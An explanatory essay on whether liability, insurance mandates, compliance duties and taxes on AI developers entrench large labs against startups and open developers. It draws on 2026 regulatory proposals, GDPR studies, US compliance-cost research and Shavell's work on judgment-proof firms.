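# Do costly AI rules entrench large labs against startups and open developers?

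## What cost-raising AI rules are and why some say they protect large labs

A government can make AI development more expensive without forbidding it by holding developers liable for harm, taxing them, or requiring insurance, testing and reporting. Supporters of these cost-raising rules mostly want safer AI, or want somebody to pay when AI does damage. Critics reply that the rules end up protecting the largest developers, because a rich lab can afford the added costs and a startup, a university group or a volunteer project often can't.

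By November 2023, venture capitalists, heads of midsize software firms and open-source advocates were already warning that AI laws could kill competition in a new field (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The dispute intensified in 2026, when the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them) began asking for much heavier regulation. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a US law that would require risk assessments and audits, place outside evaluators inside the labs, and limit how fast labs can use AI to build better AI. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called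 Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning the bending of a rule to serve the firms it regulates. He wrote that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb."

Startup founders had said much the same at an Axios roundtable in New York that June. Dmitri Mirakyan, co-founder of the startup Creed, said he saw a lot of attempts to use regulation to widen the barrier to entry. Josh Schwartz, who runs Phaselaw, said it was nearly impossible for a company to comply with every privacy law that might apply to it. Others worried that regulators would give the largest firms first access to new frontier models. Axios's account does not mention liability or insurance. The founders objected to fifty sets of state rules and late access to models, and a single national law, even a strict one, would solve the first problem.

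The American Innovators Network, which sponsored the roundtable, is a coalition that lobbies for what it calls "little tech." It named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator among its partners at its launch. A year before the roundtable, it was campaigning against the RAISE Act, New York's bill on frontier AI, according to City & State New York's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). The founders may still be right about their own businesses, but they are not a random sample of startups.

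The dispute also doesn't divide neatly between startups and labs. Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have both backed a $100 million political fund that opposes burdensome AI regulation. In 2026, according to PPC Land, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would shield frontier developers from civil liability for catastrophes. So at least one lab has asked for some costly rules while trying to avoid other costs.

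### Four kinds of rule

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. Under negligence, the usual standard in American injury law, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it was careless. The closest current example is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

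A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, would go further. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would not require victims to prove even a defect, though it would cover only catastrophes (such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage) and only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs (arithmetic operations). If a lab tested a model thoroughly before releasing it and somebody still built a bioweapon with its help, the lab would be liable under the bill, whereas a court applying negligence would ask whether the testing was good enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses a passage in which Amodei argues for keeping the standard of reasonable care and adding regulation.

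An insurance mandate is a legal duty to hold a set amount of cover before developing or releasing a model. A familiar precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators of American nuclear reactors to carry liability insurance. An AI version might keep a lab from releasing a model until it held, for instance, $1 billion of cover. If no insurer would sell that cover, the mandate would in effect ban the release, and many insurers are already trying to avoid AI risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a press report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies by April 2026.

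Compliance duties are tasks a developer must do even if nothing goes wrong, such as testing, documenting and reporting. A New York State Senate bill, for example, called for frontier developers to make standardized disclosures and promptly report critical safety incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a heavier requirement that every model above a compute threshold undergo third-party testing, and compared it to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats airplanes.

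Taxes come up less often, but in the same essay Amodei suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" could help pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently shrinks the demand for labor. A tax on AI companies would make AI more expensive to develop, even though its purpose would be to raise money.

A ban differs from a cost-raising rule because no lab can get past it by spending more. Lorica (2026) makes roughly this distinction in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. He separates proposals to pause recursive self-improvement (AI improving the process that builds AI) or prohibit superintelligence from requirements such as evaluating an internal model before using it to develop its successor, which he finds more practical, at least in principle. Real proposals combine the two. Amodei would let the government block a model that presents unacceptable risks, so his plan would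 raise costs for everyone and impose a ban on some. He has also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to build the next one, in which case the burden on the lab would be delay.

### Why the form of the cost matters

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm produces or sells, and a variable cost grows with output. In a hypothetical example, an annual audit costs $2 million. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of its revenue on the audit, while a startup with $4 million in revenue would spend half. If the rule were instead a tax of 2 percent of revenue, the lab would owe $400 million and the startup $80,000. Both rules raise costs, but only the audit gives the lab an obvious advantage.

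Compliance costs tend to be fixed or mostly fixed. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, said on the Lawfare podcast that impact assessments require a sizable team, or the money to hire one, to work out how people might misuse a product long after its release. Liability behaves more like a variable cost, since a model with more users has more chances to hurt somebody, though a firm with too few assets to pay damages, which lawyers call judgment-proof, may avoid much of that cost. Insurance premiums probably fall somewhere between fixed and variable costs.

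So Sacks's charge fits audits and reports better than it fits liability or a tax on revenue, and he seems to agree. In September he told the labs to slow down on their own if they wished, and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He thinks product liability already disciplines them. A person can oppose one cost-raising rule because it favors large labs and still accept another.

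### Who develops AI in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are generally counted among the few American frontier labs that lead the field. Other companies with the money to train very large models, including Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, are level with them or just behind. The boundary between the two groups is loose, and the Future of Life Institute counts Meta as a frontier developer. Most of the leading models are closed, meaning that customers send requests over the internet and never receive a copy of the model.

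Open developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Many of the best-known open developers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Open models account for about 20 percent of usage but only about 4 percent of revenue, according to research from MIT and Georgia Tech reported in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). Open developers therefore have little revenue to cover fixed compliance costs unless, like Alibaba, they have other businesses to draw on.

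Application startups build products on someone else's model and may never train a large one. Most of the founders at the Axios roundtable seem to belong to this group. Academics study existing models and train smaller ones, and few universities could pay for a frontier training run.

People on both sides of the debate wrongly treat small developers and open developers as one group. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, released the weights of its Llama models. Phaselaw is small but releases no weights, so a rule about releasing them would not affect it. The distinction matters in both liability schemes above. The European directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer project can be exempt while a startup that sells its software is liable. The Future of Life Institute's bill, by contrast, would exempt startups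 and universities but make a frontier developer that releases weights liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any derivative model.

Startups and open developers do depend on each other. Sacks has said that the coding startup Cursor and Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines both built on Kimi K2.5, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was objecting to attacks on Chinese models as products of intellectual property theft, which is a separate issue from costly AI rules. But if he is right about the two companies, a rule that drove open developers away would also hurt startups that had never released a model, because they would have to buy from the closed labs.

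The AI market was already concentrated before any of the proposed rules existed. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, and three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings. Entrenchment is a stronger charge, because it means a lasting lead that rests on barriers to rivals and not only on a better product. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, an essay from the R Street Institute, argues that chips, data and scale already favor a handful of firms, and that safety rules those firms help to write become one more barrier. If that's correct, it will be hard to tell how much of any future concentration came from the rules.

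### The claim, link by link

"Costly rules entrench large labs" sounds like one claim, but it needs several things to be true, and the argument over what to do about it needs a couple more:

1. The cost falls more heavily on some developers than on others.
2. Some of the developers under most pressure leave, or never start.
3. Their absence makes the frontier more concentrated.
4. A more concentrated frontier races more slowly, or its members find it easier to agree to slow down.
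5. Concentration does harm of its own, for instance through higher prices or through the power it gives a few companies.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A rule that applies only above a size threshold can put its whole cost on the largest labs. (Sacks objects that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundred times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes's *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).) Small companies may also close without changing the frontier. If a dozen application startups closed because of state privacy laws, that would be bad for them and their customers, but the number of frontier labs would stay the same. The exits that matter most for the frontier are those of companies that might have caught up with the leaders, or whose free models hold down the leaders' prices.

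People who accept the first three links can still disagree about whether the result is good. The policy team at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) objects to this result, writing that without startups, "large, deep-pocketed incumbents will control the market." (Incumbents are firms already established when a rule is introduced.) Someone who worries more about a race between labs could welcome the same forecast because fewer labs would be racing. So could someone who fears models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, a risk that safety advocates have long raised, as VandeHei and Allen note in reply to Sacks.

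Many people who dislike the power of the large labs still want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a race among a handful of unconstrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he doesn't want its leader to design the rules. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), objects that the labs want their own regulator and immunity from the laws against collusion. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, reverse the critics' argument by blaming today's concentration on Congress's failure to regulate the search engines, app stores and cloud services that AI now runs on. They want a new expert agency to make up for that failure.

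## How fixed compliance costs change who can enter a market

A fixed compliance cost of F dollars takes up a fraction F/R of a firm's revenue R, so the $2 million audit was a much heavier burden for the startup than for the lab. But a startup can survive a bill that is very large relative to its revenue, as long as its investors expect it to grow. A critic who argues that the rule leads to fewer companies therefore also has to show that it changes somebody's decision to start a company or keep it going.

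### A worked example

Economists usually model the decision to enter a market by assuming that firms keep entering until the next one could not cover its fixed costs. Each new firm makes the market less profitable for the others, because they share the same customers and compete harder on price.

In a hypothetical market, customers spend $900 million a year and n identical firms split the sales equally, so each sells 900/n million dollars' worth. Assume that more rivals mean thinner margins, so each firm keeps 1/n of its sales after paying the costs that grow with output. Each firm then earns 900/n² million dollars before fixed costs. If fixed costs are $9 million per firm, the market can support at most ten firms. Each sells $90 million, keeps a tenth of it and breaks even. With an eleventh firm, each would earn only $7.4 million before fixed costs and lose money.

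Suppose the government now requires tests, reports and audits that cost every firm $16 million a year, however much it sells. Each firm's fixed costs rise from $9 million to $25 million, and the market has room for only six firms. A 10 percent levy on earnings before fixed costs would instead leave room for nine, because each would earn $11.1 million, pay $1.1 million and still cover its $9 million in fixed costs.

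| Invented case | Fixed costs per firm | Firms that fit | Earnings per firm before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $9 million | 10 | $9 million |
| 10 percent levy on earnings | $9 million | 9 | $11.1 million, or $10 million after the levy |
| $16 million of compliance | $25 million | 6 | $25 million |

If the government instead taxed only the profit left after fixed costs, all ten firms would stay, because a firm that just breaks even would owe nothing.

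The six firms that survive the compliance rule each sell $150 million instead of $90 million, but their profits are no higher because compliance costs use up the extra margin. Under other assumptions, incumbents can profit from a rival's exit. Customers pay about 8 percent more because the margin has risen from a tenth of the price to a sixth.

The table makes the levy look gentler than it is, because the levy collects only $1.1 million from each firm while the compliance rule costs each one $16 million. A 64 percent levy would also take $16 million from each of six firms and leave room for only six. When all firms are the same size, the number that can enter depends on how much each one pays, and hardly on whether the charge is a fixed cost or a percentage levy.

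When firms' earnings differ, it matters whether a compliance cost is flat or proportional to earnings. Suppose two firms each have fixed costs of $9 million, and before those costs one earns $100 million and the other $20 million. A flat compliance cost of $16 million per firm would leave the small firm with $4 million, which is less than its fixed costs, so it would close. A proportional levy that raised the same $32 million in total would take about 27 percent of each firm's earnings. The small firm would keep $14.7 million, enough to cover its fixed costs and stay open.

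The critics' mechanism works only if the compliance cost is large relative to the market's other fixed costs, firms differ in size, and the rule applies to small firms. American rules often don't apply to small firms.

### Who pays for compliance in the United States

The smallest firms devote the smallest share of their budgets to compliance, according to Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. If compliance were purely a fixed cost, they would devote the largest share. The three economists judged which of 19,636 task descriptions in a database of occupations had to do with regulation, then matched the tasks to wage records from about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014. This gave them the share of each firm's payroll that goes to regulatory work, whether done by a full-time compliance officer or by somebody else as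 part of another job.

The average firm spends 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance under the narrowest definition, and 3.33 percent under a broader one that includes tax compliance. On the narrow definition, the share rises from about 1.1 percent for the smallest firms to 1.67 percent for firms with around 500 employees, then falls as firms grow larger. Mid-sized firms spend a share of payroll about 18 percent higher than the largest firms do. The pattern also holds among single-state firms, and it is weaker in manufacturing and utilities than in finance or retail.

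Trebbi and colleagues considered three forces that could produce this shape. Fixed costs would explain the fall on the right-hand side, because a large firm can spread specialists' salaries over more business. The payroll data fit this explanation, since specialists' share of compliance spending almost triples between firms of 50 employees and firms of 5,000.

The rise on the left could come from tiered rules, which exempt small firms or impose lighter requirements on them. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* gives the example of securities rules that apply only to publicly traded companies, most of which are large. The rise could also come from uneven enforcement, because small firms may not bother to comply if inspectors rarely visit them.

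To separate the effect of rules from the effect of enforcement, the economists used records from twelve federal agencies to track changes in the hours of compliance work each agency's rules required and in the number of regulatory staff it employed. Some tasks inside firms grew when the required hours rose, and others grew when the agency hired more staff. The tasks that respond to new rules account for 97 percent of the spending gap between small and mid-sized firms, while spending on the tasks that respond to enforcement is flat across firm sizes. Small firms seem to spend less mainly because fewer rules apply to them, and there is little sign that they benefit from weaker enforcement.

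Where a rule has no exemption, small firms can instead face higher costs relative to their size than large ones. Trebbi and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Hopkins in which the smallest firms' paperwork and tax costs, as a share of turnover, were about twice those of the largest. They also cite 1990 work by Thomas that found drug regulation had large negative effects on small pharmaceutical companies.

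The payroll study covers only existing firms, a serious gap for studying entry because it misses founders who read the rules and gave up. It also doesn't separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and building a compliance system, which is probably the cost that matters most to someone deciding whether to start. And it leaves out outside lawyers and consultants, whom a ten-person firm may rely on more than a large one does.

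Even so, the inverted U is a reason to distinguish the smallest companies from mid-sized ones. Legislators can protect the smallest firms and regularly do, but the protection seems to end at around the size where a firm might start to challenge the market leaders. In AI, a company of 500 people may already be training large models. A rule could therefore exempt all the smallest startups and still be hardest on the companies most likely to catch up with the leaders.

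### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, is a better test of the effects of a rule that takes effect all at once. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. Firms that handle the personal data of people in the EU must keep records of how they use it, secure it, and correct or delete it on request, and many must appoint a data protection officer. The law applied to more than 20 million firms, with no minimum size, according to slides by Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The maximum fine is 4 percent of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher, so it can exceed a small firm's annual revenue.

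#### Websites and their vendors

Most websites get services such as advertising, visitor counts and video hosting from outside vendors. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the sites' use of vendors fell by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent.

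The 17 percent increase started from a low base. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and a number near zero for a market of tiny firms. Across all vendors, this index rose from 146 to 171, which is still very low. In advertising, it rose from 348 to 436. Audience measurement, where Google Analytics dominates, looks the most entrenched, but its index was already 4,116 before the law took effect and rose to 4,355 afterwards.

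The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), reports that both the drop in vendor use and the rise in concentration had disappeared overall within months, by the end of 2018. They persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that vendor use recovered because websites stopped worrying about enforcement. Regulators imposed no penalties on websites over their vendors in 2018, and in a later survey 21 of the 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology to do their job. Vendor use also recovered less where regulators had a reputation for strictness. Part of the rebound may reflect websites adding vendors anyway as the technology improved. Either way, firms expected enforcement when the early figures were recorded and had seen little of it by the time of the later ones.

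Their model explains the concentration without a fixed compliance cost. In it, a website that shares data illegally risks losing 4 percent of its revenue. If the website puts the chance of punishment at α, its expected revenue falls by the fraction 0.04α, so the threat works much like a small tax on revenue. The website is then willing to pay less for vendors' services, and the vendors with the highest costs lose their customers first. The number of vendors falls, and those that remain have larger market shares. A cost that grows with revenue can therefore also concentrate a market if the firms in it are unequal to begin with.

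Websites may also have preferred large vendors because those vendors seemed legally safer. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020), in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, point out that under the GDPR a website can share responsibility for violations by the vendors it uses. This gives a cautious publisher a reason to choose a vendor with a big legal department. They followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that Google gained market share, while every other vendor lost share or kept the same share. The changes also appeared on sites aimed at people outside the EU, which the law did not bind.

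Two teams using different data thus found that the large vendors did relatively well at first. Neither team measured prices or profits in a way that would show whether Google gained in absolute terms.

#### Apps

The most dramatic figures come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which used data on 4.1 million Google Play Store apps from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the entry of new ones. Using a model of app supply and demand, it also estimated that the law lowers the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

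The apps that vanished had held only about 3.3 percent of the market, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022). The drop in new apps is more worrying. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so having fewer of them means fewer hits as well as fewer failures. The number of new apps that became substantially successful fell by more than 40 percent. If that result is right, a regulator who looked only at the companies that closed would badly underestimate the harm the rule did.

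Researchers at the University of Oxford doubt the study's conclusion, or at least don't think anyone can know whether it is right. The study lacks a control group, and the obvious candidate is Apple's App Store, where the same law applied. The number of apps there did not collapse in a comparable way. It held steady in early 2018 and then fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million, continuing a decline that had begun in 2016.

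The critics also point to Google's own changes to its app store as a rival explanation. In December 2017, Google announced that it would require apps to support newer versions of Android, and it was removing apps that were outdated, copied from others or missing a privacy policy. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from the store on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Google was also changing its review process and search rankings, which could explain some of the fall in new apps. Janßen and colleagues had ruled out changes in Google's policies because of their timing, but the Oxford group says they missed this purge.

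The Oxford objection is strong enough that "a third of apps" shouldn't be cited as the effect of a privacy law. But the same study included a survey of 650 German app developers, and a purge by Google can't explain their answers. One in seven said they had taken an app off the market because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided against launching an app they had already developed. People may exaggerate when asked whether regulation hurt them, which would overstate the effect, but the survey also missed developers who had quit altogether by 2019, which would understate it. The results make it hard to believe that the true effect was zero, but they can't establish whether it was 5 percent or 30 percent.

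#### How large the costs were

Studies of costs across whole economies have found smaller effects. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) used seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider to compare firms that operate only within the EU with similar American firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms were storing 26 percent less data and using 15 percent less computation than the American firms.

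From this they inferred how much the law had raised the cost of data. A firm that finds data more expensive will use less of it relative to computation, so they attributed to the law any cutback by European firms that cloud prices and industry trends couldn't explain. The estimated increase averaged 22 percent. It was 29 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and 14 percent for the largest fifth. So the cost that grows with data use also fell more heavily on small firms, perhaps because large ones had better systems for managing data.

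But data is a small part of most firms' spending. Total production costs rose by about 0.6 percent for software companies, 0.2 percent for services and 0.1 percent for manufacturers. Increases that small probably closed few firms. These figures leave out fixed costs, however, which are what the entry model is about. For those, Demirer and colleagues can only cite surveys, which estimate compliance costs at about $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. If those estimates are roughly right, GDPR compliance was not a purely fixed cost, since large firms paid about 40 times as much. It would still have been a heavier burden for a small business, because a large company's revenue is often hundreds of times greater.

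Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, looked at profits instead. They studied more than 276,000 patent-holding firms outside the EU, comparing those in industries that sell a lot to European consumers with those in industries that sell little. Across all the firms, they found no significant effect on profits or sales. Among technology companies, profits fell by 2.1 percent in the most exposed industries and sales did not change. Their earlier account, *The GDPR effect*, estimated that companies selling to Europe lost 8 percent of their profits on average. That figure is still quoted, but they have since replaced it.

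The drop in profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019 onwards. The added spending was mostly on one-off expenses rather than regular operating costs, which is consistent with companies rebuilding their computer systems once. A one-off cost can still keep out newcomers, because each has to buy or build a compliant system that incumbents have already paid for. How much of a barrier this is depends on whether vendors start selling ready-made systems, and an industry of such vendors grew up for privacy compliance.

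Frey and Presidente found that small firms did worse than large ones when they measured size by number of employees or total assets, but found no difference when they measured it by sales. They warn that their database over-represents large, old and productive companies, so it isn't well suited to comparing small and large firms.

Johnson (2023) reviews the literature in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and concludes that economists have "largely—though not universally" documented harms to firms. He also stresses that a suitable control group is hard to find because the law covered so much of the world's business at once. Together, the studies support a modest version of the critics' claim, that small firms bore relatively more of the cost and large vendors gained market share for a while. The evidence that the law permanently closed markets to newcomers is much thinner, and the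 largest estimates are the least reliable.

### Does regulation explain the decline in American startups?

If compliance costs generally kept new companies out, the most heavily regulated industries should have lost the most startups. Researchers can test this in the United States, where newly opened businesses fell from 13.7 percent of all businesses in 1980 to 11.7 percent just before the recession that began in 2007. Federal regulation grew over the same period, but that alone doesn't show that it caused the decline.

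In *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) found no significant relationship between how heavily an industry was regulated and the rates at which businesses opened and jobs appeared and disappeared in it. They measured regulation with RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall," "must" and "prohibited" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage applies to. Waste management, for instance, scores more than ten times as high as courier services. Entrepreneurship was declining in lightly regulated industries as well as in heavily regulated ones. They still found no significant relationship when they allowed for delayed effects, looked at different kinds of regulation, and traced the effects of rules through supply chains.

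They also explain why the simple story might fail. A rule can make an industry smaller without changing how quickly new firms replace old ones. And some rules help newcomers. If health inspections make diners more willing to try an unfamiliar restaurant, more restaurants may open. In the invented market, such a rule would raise the $900 million that customers spend. But with compliance costing each firm $16 million, customers would have to spend $2.5 billion for the market to support ten firms.

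The weak point in this research is its use of word counts to measure regulation. Trebbi and colleagues tested RegData against several episodes in which the change in regulation was well known. When Congress exempted oil and gas producers from some environmental rules in 2005, the industry's RegData score went up, because writing an exemption adds words. When Congress tightened the rules on credit card issuers in 2009, RegData did not register the effect. Their own payroll measure moved in the right direction both times. A poor measure of regulation will tend to hide a real effect, although Goldschlag and Tabarrok tried to correct for measurement error. Other research using the same word counts has linked regulation to fewer new firms, particularly small ones, so the absence of an effect isn't settled either.

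Their finding rules out the broadest form of the claim, so the decline in American startups can't be treated as proof of what regulation does. But an average over every federal rule, from food labels to mine safety, can't show whether a particular rule would keep companies out of a particular market. Drug approval could be a serious barrier to small pharmaceutical companies even if most federal rules make no difference to entry.

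### Which parts of this apply to AI

The largest difference between the GDPR and most proposals for frontier AI is coverage. The GDPR applied to nearly every firm that handled personal data, including two-person app studios, while a rule that starts at a high compute threshold would not directly affect similarly small AI developers. The GDPR is a better guide to the laws that founders at the Axios roundtable complained about than to these proposals. Phaselaw's problem of complying with many privacy laws at once resembles what the German developers described, and it has little to do with whether Anthropic must hire an auditor.

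The size of the compliance bill relative to a company's other fixed costs matters just as much. In the worked example, compliance nearly tripled each firm's fixed costs. Suppose instead that the market is a hundred times larger, with customers spending $90 billion and each of ten firms having fixed costs of $900 million for chips and researchers. A $16 million compliance bill would then leave the tenth firm short of breaking even by less than 2 percent of its fixed costs, on sales of $9 billion, and no investor can forecast a market that precisely. Compliance would have to cost each lab $1.6 billion a year to cut the number of labs from ten to six at that scale.

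Audits and reports are unlikely to cost that much, but a delay might. During the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei has suggested, expensive chips and staff may be underused, and the wait would hurt a lab with only one promising model more than a lab with several. We can't estimate the size of that cost from studies of payrolls and privacy officers.

Ordinary compliance costs would weigh most heavily on AI companies that are large enough for the rules to apply but small enough to struggle with the costs. These companies correspond to the firms at the top of the inverted U. Their number depends on where legislators set the threshold and how steeply the duties increase above it. Companies just below the threshold would also have a reason to stay there. Economists have documented this behavior in Europe, where firms cluster at sizes that escape heavier rules.

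The behavior of websites in 2018 may apply to AI more directly than any of the cost estimates. A hospital or bank that could share the blame for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to buy from a supplier with lawyers, certificates and a long record, even if a startup's product is just as good. This would help large labs even if the startup had no compliance costs, so a threshold that exempted the startup from the rule wouldn't prevent it. The exemption could even make things worse for the startup if customers took it to mean that nobody had checked the product.

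Websites also went back to their old vendors when regulators didn't issue the expected fines. If an AI law had many rules but a small enforcement budget, companies might likewise rush to comply in the first months, then gradually return to their old practices. The law would then have only a mild effect on competition and, presumably, on safety.

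## How liability and insurance mandates weigh on large and small developers

No company can pay out more than it owns, so liability, unlike an audit, can burden a small developer less than a large one. Requiring developers to carry insurance increases the relative burden on small ones.

### Why liability alone is gentler on firms with little to lose

Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a possible $100,000 judgment exactly like a possible $30,000 one. If a firm with assets y has probability p of causing an accident that does harm h, its expected payment is p times the smaller of h and y, but the expected harm to everyone else is p times h.

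If two hypothetical developers each had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in harm, the expected harm would be $100 million in both cases. A lab with $100 billion in assets could pay in full, so its expected payment would also be $100 million. A startup with $50 million in assets would lose everything and its victims would recover half a cent per dollar of harm, so its expected payment would be only $500,000.

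The startup still risks a larger share of its assets, with an expected loss of 1 percent against 0.1 percent for the lab. But the lab pays for all the harm it can expect to cause, while the startup pays for only one two-hundredth of its own expected harm, which amounts to a subsidy for developers with few assets.

The same limit gives the startup less reason to be careful. If either developer could halve its risk by spending $400,000 on tests, the lab would run them because they would cut its expected payment by $50 million. The startup would cut its expected payment by only $250,000, so on money alone it would skip them.

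Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. If a court counted those tests as reasonable care, a startup that ran them would owe nothing after an accident, so it would spend $400,000 on testing to avoid an expected payment of $500,000. Under strict liability it would still owe damages after testing, so the tests would save it less. The choice between strict liability and the reasonable-care standard, which Amodei wants to keep, therefore matters for small developers as well as for labs. Negligence has this advantage only if courts can tell which tests were reasonable and whether the developer ran them, which is difficult with a new technology.

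The reasoning so far counts only the money a firm holds. A startup with $50 million in the bank may have a market value of $1 billion, which its owners would also lose if an accident finished the company. Founders also care about their reputations and about not hurting people. So the startup's incentive to avoid an accident is probably stronger than the arithmetic implies, though still well short of $10 billion.

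### What an insurance mandate changes

The startup has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium, equal to the expected payout, would be $100 million for full cover against the $10 billion accident, and nearly all of that would pay for losses the startup would never have borne. If the law required each developer to hold $1 billion of cover, the fair premium would be $10 million apiece.

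| Invented case | Lab with $100 billion | Startup with $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment, liability alone | $100 million | $0.5 million |
| Fair premium for $1 billion of cover | $10 million | $10 million |
| Premium plus remaining expected liability | $100 million | $10.4 million |
| Premium as a share of assets | 0.01 percent | 20 percent |
| Fair premium for full $10 billion cover | $100 million | $100 million, twice its assets |

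The mandate doesn't raise the lab's expected costs, because the lab would have paid for its accidents anyway and the insurer now pays part of that cost. The startup's expected costs rise about twentyfold, but it still pays for only about a tenth of the harm it can expect to cause.

A large lab might not need to buy insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell described the usual form of insurance mandates, which let a firm count its own assets toward the required amount and insure only the shortfall. A lab with $100 billion in assets could meet a $1 billion requirement by showing its balance sheet.

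It isn't obviously bad that the startup can't afford full cover. Shavell worried about people who can't afford the premium for something worth doing, such as driving to work. He thought companies were different because they can borrow against future profits. On this view, if investors expect the startup to earn more than $100 million, they will lend it the premium, and if they don't, its product isn't worth the danger it poses to others. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes a fair premium, willing lenders, and a company that collects most of the value it creates. The last assumption is doubtful for research and for software that people give away.

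Real premiums are higher than fair ones because insurers add a loading, an extra charge for administrative costs, profit and uncertainty. If an insurer with no record of AI accidents to study charged three times the fair price, the startup would pay $30 million a year, three-fifths of its assets. The lab could avoid the loading by covering its own losses. Insurers also use experience rating, charging less to customers with good safety records, and a company founded last year has no record.

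An insurance mandate's effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can verify a developer's precautions. An insurer that could verify the $400,000 tests would cut the startup's premium from $10 million to $5 million, and the startup would run them. An insurer that couldn't verify them would charge $10 million either way. After paying that premium, the startup would have $40 million left to lose instead of $50 million, so testing would save it $200,000 instead of $250,000, and the mandate would slightly weaken its incentive to test. Shavell concluded that when insurers can't observe care, it may be better to require a minimum level of assets than to require insurance. However, an asset requirement is even harder on small firms, because it excludes even those that could have paid a fair premium.

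He also thought these requirements tend to do more harm than good when the people at risk are a firm's own customers, who can take the danger into account before they buy. That reasoning might apply to a company whose accounting software makes mistakes, but it doesn't apply to the victims of a cyberattack, who never chose the model the attacker used.

### What happened in hazardous industries

If liability is lighter on firms with few assets, dangerous work should move to them, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins studied dangers such as workplace exposure to carcinogens, where disease appears long after exposure. By the time workers fall ill and sue, a small contractor may no longer exist, so a large company can protect its assets by moving the hazardous task to a separate firm. They examined how small firms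 entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors.

A related study that shares an author, Barney, Edwards and Ringleb's *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found that companies facing this kind of liability did less of their production in-house and that small firms' production in the industry rose.

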